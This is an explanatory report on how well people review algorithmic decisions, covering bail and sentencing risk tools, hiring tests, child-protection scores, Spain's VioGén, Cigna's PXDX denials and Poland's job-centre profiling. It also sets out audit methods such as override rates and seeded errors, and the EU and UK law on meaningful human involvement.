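*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports early results from the first randomised trial of the assessment, in Dane County, Wisconsin. Court staff gave the assessment to the judge only when the case number was even. The judge released people without cash bail at nearly the same rate with the assessment (705 of 948) as without it (705 of 943). The main limitation is that the trial involved only one judge, as Grimon and Mills point out.

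Using the same trial, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, asked whether the assessment made decisions more accurate. By their definition, an accurate judge releases people who would stay out of trouble and sets bail for those who would not. The early figures on new crime, converted to rates per 1,000 cases, show how a randomised trial can answer this despite the unseen outcomes:

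| | Without the assessment | With the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Released, then committed a new crime | 224 | 213 |
| Released, no new crime | 524 | 531 |
| Cash bail | 252 | 256 |

The first row counts one kind of mistake directly, and there were 11 fewer of them with the assessment. The last row includes the other kind, setting bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble, but doesn't count it separately. Because chance decided which cases came with the assessment, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would have stayed out of trouble if released. The judge released seven more of these people with the assessment, so about seven fewer must have faced bail needlessly. Together, the two kinds of mistake therefore fell by about 18 per 1,000 cases, which is far too small a difference to distinguish from chance in a trial of this size.

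Ben-Michael and colleagues likewise found no measurable gain in accuracy. They also estimated that automatically following the recommendations would have led to significantly more mistakes than the judge made in predicting missed hearings and violent crime. The recommendations tended to call for bail for too many people who posed no risk. The judge overrode them in about 25% of cases, usually to be more lenient, and those overrides seem to have helped.

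In Utah, judges overrode the same assessment in the other direction. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a trial with 9,855 cases in four counties, where judges made the first decision from written files without a hearing. When the assessment favoured release, judges who could see it still set cash bail in 72% of cases, compared with about 80% for judges who couldn't.

It is hard to say whether those overrides were mistakes, because a defendant's risk does not determine whether bail will reduce it. Suppose one defendant has a 30% chance of committing a new crime with or without bail, and another has a 20% chance without bail and 5% with it. A risk score ranks the first defendant higher, but bail would reduce only the second defendant's risk, so a judge can be right to depart from the score even when it is accurate.

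The case for the assessment in Utah also gets stronger the more harm one thinks bail does, because seeing the assessment made judges more lenient.

To estimate the unseen outcomes, Imai and colleagues compared similar cases that judges had decided differently. They used a language model to account for the arresting officer's written statement. This method works only if the data include everything that affected both the judge's decision and the defendant's later behaviour. That is more plausible in Utah than in most courts, because there was no hearing where a judge could learn something the researchers didn't know.

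### Most judges' overrides, and the exceptions

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined whether some judges override better than others, which these trials do not show. It compared judges who set bail in one American city. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have done, and most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

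Studies of this kind compare strict and lenient judges to estimate the unseen outcomes. Suppose two judges receive similar defendants. The strict judge releases 80 out of 100, and 16 of them miss court or commit a crime. The lenient judge releases 90 out of 100, and 20 do so. The ten extra releases lead to four extra incidents, so those ten defendants had a risk of about 40%. If the algorithm would have released lower-risk defendants instead, the lenient judge's choices made outcomes worse.

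The reasoning fails if the judges receive different kinds of defendants or disagree too much about who is dangerous. It is also based only on misconduct before trial, although a judge may have other reasons for a decision.

The evidence is only suggestive, but the better judges seem to have made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to have reacted less strongly to striking events. A court that wanted to let only its best judges override would first have to check that they still beat the algorithm on new cases, because a judge who makes few overrides can do so by luck.

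Public pressure doesn't seem to make judges better at deciding when to override. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), by the same researchers, found that just before an election, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. The judges returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct rates hardly changed.

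*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) studied what happened when Virginia introduced risk scores for sentencing. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence in their working paper that this reduced reoffending, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time. According to a summary of Stevenson's talk at Harvard's data science initiative (HDSI, 2021), the prison population did not fall either, although judges had been told that this was a purpose of the scores.

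Judges departed from the recommendations in systematic ways, which suggests that they had other aims. For example, a judge may treat youth as a reason for mercy even though it raises the risk score, so departing from a recommendation doesn't necessarily mean the judge is bad at predicting crime.

Ben-Michael and colleagues group this study with others that compare defendants on either side of a score's cut-off, or courts before and after they adopt a tool. With these designs, researchers can compare results for whole groups without knowing what each person would have done under a different sentence. The main weakness is that something else may have changed at the same time, which random assignment would have ruled out.

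### The same prediction with a different recommendation

A judge's willingness to override also depends on how the system presents its output. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) uses a natural experiment in Kentucky, where judges received an explicit recommendation in only some cases. Recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that judges' behaviour changed even when the algorithm's predictions stayed the same.

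Albright thinks the recommendation may have protected judges from blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can cite it. This would make release less risky for the judge without making the defendant any less likely to offend. The effect on decisions is better established than this explanation. However, the recommendations were not assigned at random, so the cases that came with one may have differed in other ways.

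Field trials that randomise the interface appear to be very rare, even among studies from 2025 and 2026. The trials in Dane County, Utah and Colorado varied whether professionals saw a score, but not its wording, the explanation beside it or the effort needed to override it. Most of the evidence on explanations and friction therefore still comes from laboratory and online experiments.

### Managers who overrule a hiring test

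Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs, such as data entry and call-centre work. Managers saw a colour-coded recommendation for each applicant, with green meaning "hire", but could choose someone else. According to an earlier version of the paper, the firms introduced the test at different times across 131 locations, so the researchers could compare locations with and without it.

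People hired with the test stayed about 15% longer in an early analysis. Workers left sooner when their managers appeared to hire against the test's recommendations more often. The researchers conclude that managers often overrule the test because of bias or poor judgement, not because they know something useful about the applicant.

Nobody can see how long rejected applicants would have stayed, so Hoffman and colleagues compared managers who had similar applicants to choose from. If managers used their discretion well, those who made more exceptions should have had better hires on average.

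The main threat to this finding is that those managers may have differed in other ways. A manager at an unpleasant workplace might struggle to recruit the recommended applicants and also lose staff quickly. Working conditions, rather than overrides, would then explain the turnover. Length of stay is also an incomplete measure of a good hire. It matters to these firms because they spend a lot on training, but a manager could reasonably prefer a very productive worker who leaves after six months to a mediocre one who stays for a year.

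### What the professionals knew

In each of these settings, professionals had information that the model lacked, but only some seem to have used it well.

| Setting | Extra information | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Allegheny hotline | The call, and the correct version of records the tool had misread | Workers partly corrected the faulty scores |
| Colorado child protection | The new report of abuse or neglect | Teams with the score did about as well as the best estimate for automatic decisions, or better |
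| Dane County bail | The police account and what lawyers said at the hearing | The judge predicted missed hearings and violent crime better than the recommendation |
| City bail courts | Details of the individual case | Most judges' overrides were worse than the algorithm |
| Hiring | Interviews | Managers who overruled the test more often made worse hires |

The child-protection workers had useful information that the Colorado score lacked. They knew the score covered only the family's history, and the new report often determined whether an investigation was justified. A manager who likes an applicant in an interview also has extra information, but it may not help much to predict how long the person will stay. This fits the finding in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis that people add most to a model when they are better than it at the task.

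The designers of the Colorado tool kept its inputs narrow, partly so that workers would remember that their own knowledge mattered. Grimon and Mills think that this and deciding in teams may both have helped. These explanations are plausible, but the trial didn't test them.

The studies also used different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues compared overrides with what the algorithm would have done, whereas the Colorado trial compared workers who had a score with workers who did not. A trial like Colorado's in the bail courts might show that the algorithm helps judges too, despite their poor overrides. So these results do not show that social workers override better than judges do.

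### Do overrides reduce discrimination?

Organisations often hope that a person will notice and correct a model's discrimination. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes an online experiment in which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether people do so. In the experiment, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose whom to hire or lend to, with recommendations from an AI programmed to be either fair or discriminatory.

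Gaudeul and colleagues reported at a conference that participants followed the AI's advice in 55% of cases, whether or not the AI discriminated. This suggests they were not filtering out discriminatory advice. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. The EU Policy Lab (2025), which ran the study, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

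The experiment only imitated hiring and lending, so nobody gained or lost a job or a loan, and participants did not have the months of experience in which a bank employee might notice a pattern. But they were professionals making the kind of choice they make at work. In a United States online experiment with a similar result, 528 participants screening job applicants reproduced the racial bias of simulated AI recommendations, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Field evidence on overrides in live lending appears to be very scarce, so these findings are the best available guide, though a weak one.

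Studies of real decisions in courts and child protection have found that overrides sometimes widened disparities. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe Albright's earlier study of bail in Kentucky, where judges overrode low or moderate risk ratings more often when the defendant was Black. Judges in whiter counties also followed the tool more closely. Both patterns widened the racial gap in detention. In Dane County, early results suggested that the assessment led to more lenient decisions for women and stricter ones for men it rated as risky, which widened an existing gap between men and women. It had little effect on racial differences.

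The results from child protection are more encouraging. After Allegheny introduced its tool, workers investigated slightly fewer reports about Black children and slightly more about white children. The Colorado trial's estimates suggest that access to the score reduced differences in harm between racial, ethnic, sex and income groups by 50–80%, but these reductions could be due to chance. An earlier version of the paper reported them as highly significant, but Grimon and Mills later found an error in how their statistical software had handled the test.

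The evidence on who gets investigated is somewhat better. Workers without the score were much more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children, and the gap largely disappeared when workers had the score. But the trial included only 170 Black children, so the size of this effect is very uncertain. Workers' discretion seems to have mattered more for Hispanic and low-income families. Automatically selecting the highest-scoring children would have led to more investigations of these families than the workers' own decisions did, with no sign that their children would have been safer.

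An organisation therefore can't predict from the model alone whether overrides will make its decisions fairer. It has to compare how often reviewers override the same recommendation for different groups, and count lenient overrides separately from harsh ones. A judge who releases 10% of the white defendants recommended for detention, and detains 10% of the Black defendants recommended for release, has the same override rate for both groups despite favouring the white defendants.

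## Telling real review from rubber-stamping

Comparing override rates between groups can expose unfair treatment, but it doesn't show whether anyone examined the cases. To find that out, an auditor should start with the organisation's own logs, which are easy to check and sometimes prove that no real review took place. Logs can't prove that review works, so the auditor needs cases with known answers to test that.

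### Read the logs for signs that nobody is checking

| Measure | What it can reveal | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | Reviewers who almost never disagree with the model | Whether the outputs they approved were right |
| Time per case | Decisions too fast for anyone to have read the case | Whether a slower reviewer was reading or making tea |
| Override rate | The most errors that reviewers could have caught, if the model's error rate is known | Whether the overrides were right |
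| Agreement between reviewers | Cases where the evidence or the rules are unclear | Mistakes that both reviewers make |
| Accuracy on cases with known answers | Overreliance and underreliance | How reviewers handle kinds of error that the test leaves out |

High agreement between reviewers can be misleading, because two reviewers who each approve 98% of outputs at random will agree on about 96% of cases without reading any of them. The second reviewer should decide without seeing the model's output or the first reviewer's decision, since a check that reuses the same output adds little. In 2016 a Spanish judge refused a restraining order to a woman whose husband killed her about a month later. The judge cited the husband's lack of a criminal record and the "negligible" risk score that police software had given her the day before.

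Agreement with the model is no better a measure, because a reviewer may have reached the same answer alone. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance. They excluded studies that recorded only accuracy, agreement with the AI or how often people switched to its answer. Twenty of the 22 experiments tested novices, so measures of appropriate reliance have had little testing on professionals.

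### Work out the most that reviewers could have caught

The override rate becomes much more useful once the auditor knows how often the model is wrong. Let *w* be the model's error rate and *o* the override rate, with *c* for the catch rate and *h* for the correct acceptance rate as before. Every override changes either a wrong output or a right one, so

*o* = *w* × *c* + (1 − *w*) × (1 − *h*)

The last part can't be negative, so *w* × *c* can't be larger than *o*. Dividing by *w* gives

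*c* ≤ *o* / *w*

If a model errs in 100 of 1,000 cases and reviewers override 20 of its outputs, they catch at most 20% of the errors. If half of those overrides change correct outputs, reviewers catch only 10%.

The model's error rate has to come from an independent check. If reviewers correct 2% of outputs and the organisation counts only those errors, it will conclude that the model is wrong 2% of the time and that reviewers catch every error. The check also needs a large enough sample. If an expert finds 30 errors in a random sample of 300 outputs, the model's true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6.6% to 13.4%. The maximum share of errors that reviewers catch could then be anywhere from 15% to 30%.

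A high override rate doesn't prove good review either. An official who overrides 20% of the 1,000 outputs at random would catch 20 of the 100 errors and reject 180 correct outputs. The formula gives an uninformative upper limit of 200%. But because there are 200 overrides and only 100 errors, the auditor can tell that at least 100 overrides changed correct outputs.

### Look for decisions made before the output appears

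Some reviewers exercise judgement in ways the override log doesn't record. From 2014, Polish job centres used a scoring tool to sort unemployed people into three profiles. The score was based on 24 questions, eight of which were filled in from existing records. About a third of people fell into the third profile, which excluded them from most forms of help, and they had no right of appeal.

Counsellors could change the profile. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology* cites ministry figures showing that they did so in only 0.58% of cases, although 49.3% of counsellors had used the option at least once. If even 5% of the profiles were wrong, counsellors corrected at most 12% of those. To change a profile, counsellors had to type a justification, and the software warned them that it recorded all changes. According to AlgorithmWatch's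 *Poland*, staff mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and they also feared trouble from supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

The figure of 0.58% still understates how much counsellors decided. They asked open questions and chose the closest answer from a list that the unemployed person couldn't see. The list of obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, so a counsellor might tick "too much competition" or "health restrictions" instead. Each choice could affect the score, but none counted as an override. An auditor should therefore compare how different reviewers fill in the same form, keep every version of the answers and sit in on some interviews.

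The labour ministry had promoted the tool as making decisions objective and transparent, but refused to disclose the scoring rules until a court ruled against it in 2016. In an official evaluation, 44% of local job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the tool ineffective and potentially discriminatory. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament should have specified the data the tool could use. The government then moved to abolish the system by December 2019.

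### Compare the time spent with the time needed

To judge whether reviewers are too fast, the auditor should time a few experienced people as they properly check a sample of cases. The auditor can then count how many real decisions took less time than the fastest proper check. An average can hide rushed reviews. If a reviewer spends two seconds on each of 90 cases and five minutes on each of the other ten, the average is still about 32 seconds.

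Average review time alone can suggest rubber-stamping, as it did at the American health insurer Cigna. The company's PXDX system checks whether a test or treatment is on Cigna's list of those accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If it isn't, the system marks the claim for denial and a company doctor signs off. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023, from internal documents, that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The reviews took about 100 hours in total, compared with the 10,000 hours they would have taken at two minutes per claim.

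Former employees said the doctors signed denials in batches without seeing patient records. One former Cigna doctor said it took 10 seconds to sign 50. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them, but declined to give details. It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews did not deny anyone care because they happened after treatment.

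An average of 1.2 seconds per claim is too short for reviewers to have read the patient's file in nearly all of these cases. It doesn't show how many denials were wrong, because a simple rule can reject many claims correctly. Appeals don't reveal that number either, since Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal. Suppose 30,000 of the 300,000 denials were wrong, and 5% of the patients affected appealed and won. Cigna would learn of 1,500 mistakes, and the other 28,500 would look like correct decisions. One patient who persisted, a doctor, needed seven months and an outside reviewer to get a $350 vitamin D test paid for.

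Two Cigna members have since sued in California, arguing that the company failed to give claims the thorough, fair and objective review that state rules require, according to The Hospitalist. Cigna says it uses technology to verify coding.

### Investigate the worst outcomes without treating each as a missed error

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. An officer answers questions about the case, and the software assigns a risk level. That level determines how much protection the woman gets, from follow-up calls to round-the-clock surveillance of the man.

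Officials told The New York Times for *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) that officers accept the risk level assigned by Spain's VioGén algorithm about 95% of the time. Eticas' external audit, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, gives the same figure. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* traces it to a 2014 study, so the three sources may not reflect separate measurements, and the figure may be well out of date.

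The New York Times also examined judicial reports on 98 women who were later killed, and found that VioGén had put 55 of them at one of its two lowest levels. That is alarming, but the levels may still have reflected danger. In 2024, 83% of active cases were in the low-risk categories, so if the levels had no connection with danger, about 81 of the 98 women would have been in those categories. The comparison is rough, because the deaths cover earlier years and women at higher levels got more protection. Martínez Garay, García Ortiz and colleagues point out that a larger share of women were killed at the higher levels than at the lower ones.

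The interior ministry replied that homicide is too rare to predict accurately, that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment, and that in others the killer was a different partner. The ministry called VioGén's role in reducing violence an "incontestable fact", and according to government figures, repeat attacks fell from 40% of cases to about 15%. But it declined to disclose the risk levels of all 247 women killed after an assessment. Eticas says it repeatedly offered the ministry a free, confidential internal audit, but the ministry did not act on the offers.

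To judge whether officers should have overridden the software, an auditor has to read each file and check what the officer knew or could easily have found out. A count of deaths doesn't show this. Lobna Hemid's husband killed her in 2022, seven weeks after police accepted the software's "low" rating. Neighbours had heard her scream during the earlier attack, but told a newspaper that police never interviewed them. This suggests a weak investigation, which a different attitude towards the software might not have fixed.

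Officers could raise the level but not lower it, so they could not correct overestimates. If the software set 10% of levels too low and officers raised 5%, they corrected at most half of the underestimates. A one-way override is reasonable when missing a danger is much worse than giving unnecessary protection. But in some places one officer looks after more than 100 women, and protecting one unnecessarily leaves less time for the others.

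Spain kept this rule when it replaced the system in 2025. Under the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025), the officer makes the final decision and may raise the level because of signs the form doesn't cover. The ministry also abolished the lowest level, whose name meant "no risk detected", partly because some women at that level had later suffered serious attacks. Officers may redo the form until they send the case to court, within 72 hours, and only the final version goes into the police report. An auditor would need the earlier versions too, since an officer who disagrees with the level could change an answer instead of overriding the result.

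### Decide a sample of cases again

An auditor can measure how often reviewers catch the model's real mistakes by having an expert decide a sample of past cases again, without seeing what the model or the reviewer chose. The sample must include outputs that reviewers accepted, because those contain the errors they missed.

Suppose officials overrode 50 of 1,000 condition codes. The expert finds that 40 of these overrides corrected a wrong code and 10 replaced a right one. The expert also checks a random sample of 300 of the 950 accepted codes and finds 15 wrong, which suggests about 48 wrong codes among all 950. The officials therefore caught 40 of about 88 errors, or 45%, and accepted about 99% of the right codes.

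The estimate is imprecise because the sample contained only 15 missed errors. Allowing for chance in that number, the catch rate could be anywhere from 36% to 63%, even after the expert has reviewed 350 cases. With a more accurate model, the sample would contain fewer errors and the estimate would be even less precise.

### Plant known errors

Seeded errors avoid this problem because the auditor decides how many there are. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands worked this way, and an organisation can run a similar test on its own reviewers.

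The errors should resemble the ones the model makes. The auditor can take them from past corrections and from the expert's sample. Past corrections alone would make the test too easy because they leave out the mistakes that reviewers missed. Common kinds of error should appear most often, with a few rare but serious ones added and reported separately. An expert with plenty of time should try the test cases first. If the expert can't find an error using the information on the reviewer's screen, the screen needs to change before anyone blames the reviewer.

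The test also needs cases where the model is right, or a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score. By the accuracy formula, if a model is right 91.4% of the time and officials catch 40% of its errors, they must accept at least 96.2% of its right outputs to match the accuracy of the model alone.

No real person should bear the consequences of a planted error. The safest method is to put an invented claim or a disguised closed case in the normal queue. The software should remove the test case before it can trigger a payment or a letter, and someone should check each day that none has slipped through. Changing the output on a real claim and restoring it later is riskier, because the restoration may fail. A police force should never plant a false "low" risk rating on a real woman's file. Staff should know that tests take place, but not when, and managers shouldn't use a few results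 to punish individuals.

The number of seeded errors determines how precise the result is. With *n* errors and a catch rate of *c*, the 95% margin is approximately

1.96 × √(*c* × (1 − *c*) / *n*)

| Seeded errors | Caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 40% | 26% to 54% |
| 200 | 80 | 40% | 33% to 47% |
| 400 | 160 | 40% | 35% to 45% |

Fifty errors are enough to show that reviewers miss a lot, but not whether a new screen has raised the catch rate from 40% to 50%. Halving the uncertainty in the catch rate takes four times as many errors.

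The formula assumes that each result is independent, but a careful official may catch nearly all the errors they see and a careless one hardly any, so it is better to spread the errors across many officials. If results for the same official have a correlation of 0.1, giving 20 errors to each of 10 officials widens the margin of error from about 7 percentage points to 12, while giving four to each of 50 officials widens it only to about 8.

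Spreading the test out also keeps errors from becoming suspiciously common. If those 50 officials each handle 40 claims a day, 200 seeded errors over 20 working days make up only one claim in 200.

### Find out why reviewers miss errors

A poor catch rate shows that review isn't working, but the remedy depends on the cause.

Too many cases per reviewer is the easiest cause of rubber-stamping to spot. In 2014 each Polish counsellor had 234 unemployed people on average. One office reported interviewing 60 to 70 people a day for about seven minutes each, which fills a working day. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less, which left at most 15 seconds for each question the counsellor had to answer. The remedy is to hire more reviewers or send them fewer cases. The experiment in which GPT-4o decided the statements it was confident about supports sending fewer cases, but its participants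 were online workers without a backlog. An organisation could test this by halving the caseload for some reviewers and giving all reviewers the same seeded errors.

Time targets can produce the same haste even when there are enough staff. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many PXDX cases each had handled. Spatola argues that productivity targets and approval from superiors can make it rational for workers to rely on the system. The remedy is to assess reviewers on cases with known answers instead of ranking them by speed. In the maze experiments, a larger bonus for right answers reduced overreliance, which suggests that incentives can help, although solving a maze isn't much like reviewing insurance claims.

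If staff expect trouble for disagreeing, the organisation should make overriding as easy as accepting and protect people who override in good faith. The Polish counsellors' reluctance and the hospital trial, in which a nearly hard stop led many more clinicians to drop an order, both show that obstacles change behaviour. They don't show that removing obstacles improves decisions, so the auditor should measure both rates again after the change.

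Missing information needs a different remedy. A reviewer who can see only the model's conclusion has nothing to check it against. Two former Cigna doctors said that the claims they received for denial lacked even basic facts about the patient. Reviewers need the evidence behind the case, ideally including some the model didn't have. Radiologists who saw the patient's clinical history made errors that were smaller, but only by 4%. Under Spain's 2025 protocol, officers should compare information from several sources and leave as few questions as possible marked "not known". That should help both the software and the officer, but the protocol is not evidence that it does.

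Reviewers also find errors hard to catch when they are rare. Selective review makes errors more common among the cases reviewers see. Regularly planting errors might keep reviewers alert, and prompt feedback on the ones they missed would give them examples to learn from. The evidence is indirect. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session, but the experiment did not test a remedy.

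Loss of skill is the slowest cause to appear. Spatola found that people became worse at noticing errors after relying on direct answers, which may be an example. He also says that people who adapt to highly automated work gradually become less able to resist going along with the system. His article summarises his own experiments without giving sample sizes or effect sizes, so it is hard to know how large the problem is.

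These findings could reflect lost skill or just less checking, and an auditor can find out which by having reviewers decide some cases without the model. If reviewers do as well alone as they did a year ago but catch fewer of the model's errors, they still have the skill but aren't using it. Participants in the heart-sound experiment showed this pattern within a single session. If reviewers' unaided accuracy has also fallen, they have lost skill and need practice.

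New staff may never acquire the skill. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, the industry analyst Fern Halper gives the example of call centres where AI agents take the routine calls and people handle the exceptions. Junior staff then miss the routine calls that would have taught them how to handle difficult ones. This is an analyst's observation, not a measured effect, but it is a good reason to track new and experienced reviewers separately.

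Spatola's results suggest choosing tools that help people think through a case instead of just giving them the answer. Regularly working without the model is another remedy, though its benefit for people who review AI outputs is largely unproven. Trying it takes little time, since an official who handles 200 claims a week could answer only four of them before seeing the model's answer.

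## What the law requires of a human reviewer, and who is answerable

Weak human review can cause legal trouble as well as bad decisions. In the European Union and Britain, extra rules apply when software alone makes an important decision about someone, and an organisation can't avoid them just by having an employee click "approve". Designers therefore need to know when a person's involvement is enough to take a decision outside those rules.

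### Before the decision or after it

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on a person or affect them to a similar degree. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treats Article 22 as a ban in principle that applies whether or not anyone objects. Such a decision is allowed only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

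A reviewer who takes a real part before a decision is made can keep it outside Article 22, while one who steps in afterwards is a safeguard for a decision that software has already made.

In 2019 Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), summarised what European guidance requires of people who review or intervene in decisions. Someone who reviews a recommendation must weigh it up and interpret it, and must not routinely apply it. The guidance, as quoted by the ICO, requires anyone who intervenes later to have "the appropriate authority and capability to change the decision".

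The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22, but by March 2026 a draft from the EU's member states appeared to have dropped that change, according to the campaign group EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

### A credit score that counted as a decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay loans. After SCHUFA sent a lender negative information about a woman known in court as OQ, the lender refused her a loan. She asked the agency what data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions.

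In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU rejected that argument because of how banks used the scores. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases. The CJEU held that a score with such a determining role is itself a decision under Article 22. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced the score automatically, so nothing a bank employee did later could change the fact that this decision was automated.

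The judges were also concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score. The bank generally couldn't explain it either, because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated it.

After the judgment, a company that sells credit scores can no longer assume that involving its customers' staff in the decision keeps those scores outside Article 22. The judgment did not outlaw the scores, and the German court still had to decide whether German law authorised them under one of the article's exceptions.

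The CJEU set no percentage for how often a bank must follow a score, and the rate of agreement alone doesn't show how much the score influenced decisions. Suppose loan officers refuse 95% of applicants with low scores. If they would have refused 92% of the same applicants without seeing the scores, the scores changed few decisions. If they would have refused only 40%, the scores decided more than half of the applications. A bank could find out by hiding the score from officers in a random sample of cases. The judgment doesn't require this test, but the test measures how strongly decisions depend on the score, which was the central issue in the case.

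### Drivers for Uber and Ola

Eight months earlier, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had ruled on cases in which drivers sued two ride-hailing companies to find out how software had made decisions about them.

Uber closed the accounts of several drivers it suspected of fraud. Its software flagged suspicious behaviour, but Uber said a specialist team then investigated and made the decision. A lower court accepted this in 2021. The appeal court did not, because Uber had not shown that its staff's involvement was much more than symbolic. Having a review team was not enough without evidence of what it had done in these drivers' cases.

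Ola's case depended more on the effects of automation. Its software scored drivers on the probability of fraud and profiled their earnings. The court held that Article 22 covered both the scores and the profiles because software produced them without human involvement and they could significantly affect a driver's work. Ola had to explain the main criteria and the role they played.

In the Uber case, the company claimed that humans had reviewed its decisions but could not prove it. In SCHUFA, a person made the decision after a score had largely determined it. Officials at a benefits office could repeat the first failure by approving refusals without reading them, or the second by reading each file carefully but refusing almost everyone whom a model rates as ineligible.

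### Article 14 as a list of design requirements

Article 22 of the GDPR concerns decisions about people, and the EU's AI Act also regulates the design of the systems behind those decisions. Article 14 of the Act requires that people can effectively oversee *high-risk* systems, which include tools for screening job applicants, scoring borrowers and assessing eligibility for public benefits.

The fourth paragraph lists what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do. The left and middle columns below follow the European Commission's *Article 14*, and the right column gives one way to meet each requirement.

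| Clause | What the reviewer must be able to do | What a designer could build |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it and detect malfunctions | A note on where the model fails, based on recent checks, and an alert when its error rate changes |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Practice cases with wrong outputs, followed by feedback on the ones the reviewer missed |
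| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | A plain statement of what a score predicts, beside evidence that the reviewer can check it against |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | An override that takes no more effort than accepting, and a way to finish the case without the model |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | A stop button that records which steps are complete and prevents half-finished actions |

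Meeting clause (a) takes more than an attentive reviewer. Few participants in the heart-sound experiment mentioned the AI's decline without prompting. Software that compares the model's outputs with known answers would probably detect such a decline sooner.

Clause (b) is the weakest of the five as a design requirement, because people can be aware of automation bias and still show it. The physicians who followed the errors planted in ChatGPT's answers had taken a course on evaluating its output. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, also finds the clause hard to enforce. The duty falls mainly on the *provider*, the company that supplies the system, although much of the bias comes from the setting where people use it. A provider that puts a warning on the screen still can't stop a customer from giving each official 200 claims a day.

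Other parts of the Act partly fill this gap. The provider may build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The first paragraph of Article 14 also requires more than awareness, because people must be able to oversee the system "effectively". A provider that had measured reviewers' catch rate could make a much better case that it meets this standard than one that had only written a warning.

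It is unclear whether clause (d) permits one-way overrides, such as the Spanish police rule that lets officers raise a risk level but not lower it. The requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", which may allow such a limit, but a designer should be ready to justify it.

Article 14 is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this as disproportionate for police, migration, border and asylum work.

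### When Article 14 applies

None of this binds anyone yet. The high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. They left the text of Article 14 alone. The new dates are:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits
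- **2 August 2028** for AI in products already subject to EU safety law under Annex I, such as medical devices
- **2 August 2030** for high-risk systems intended for public authorities that were already in use before the rules started to apply

Other existing systems have to comply only if their design changes significantly after the relevant start date. A bank could therefore keep using an old scoring model for years without meeting Article 14, though Article 22 would still apply to its decisions.

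The same regulation weakened a duty that already applies. Organisations used to have to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they must take measures to help staff develop that knowledge, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. An organisation can meet this duty with a course that doesn't help anyone catch errors.

### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

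Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a shift from a general ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. The new articles apply from 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive.

They also put the question of human involvement into the law itself. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. According to the draft guidance in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM stands for automated decision-making), the person should:

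- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
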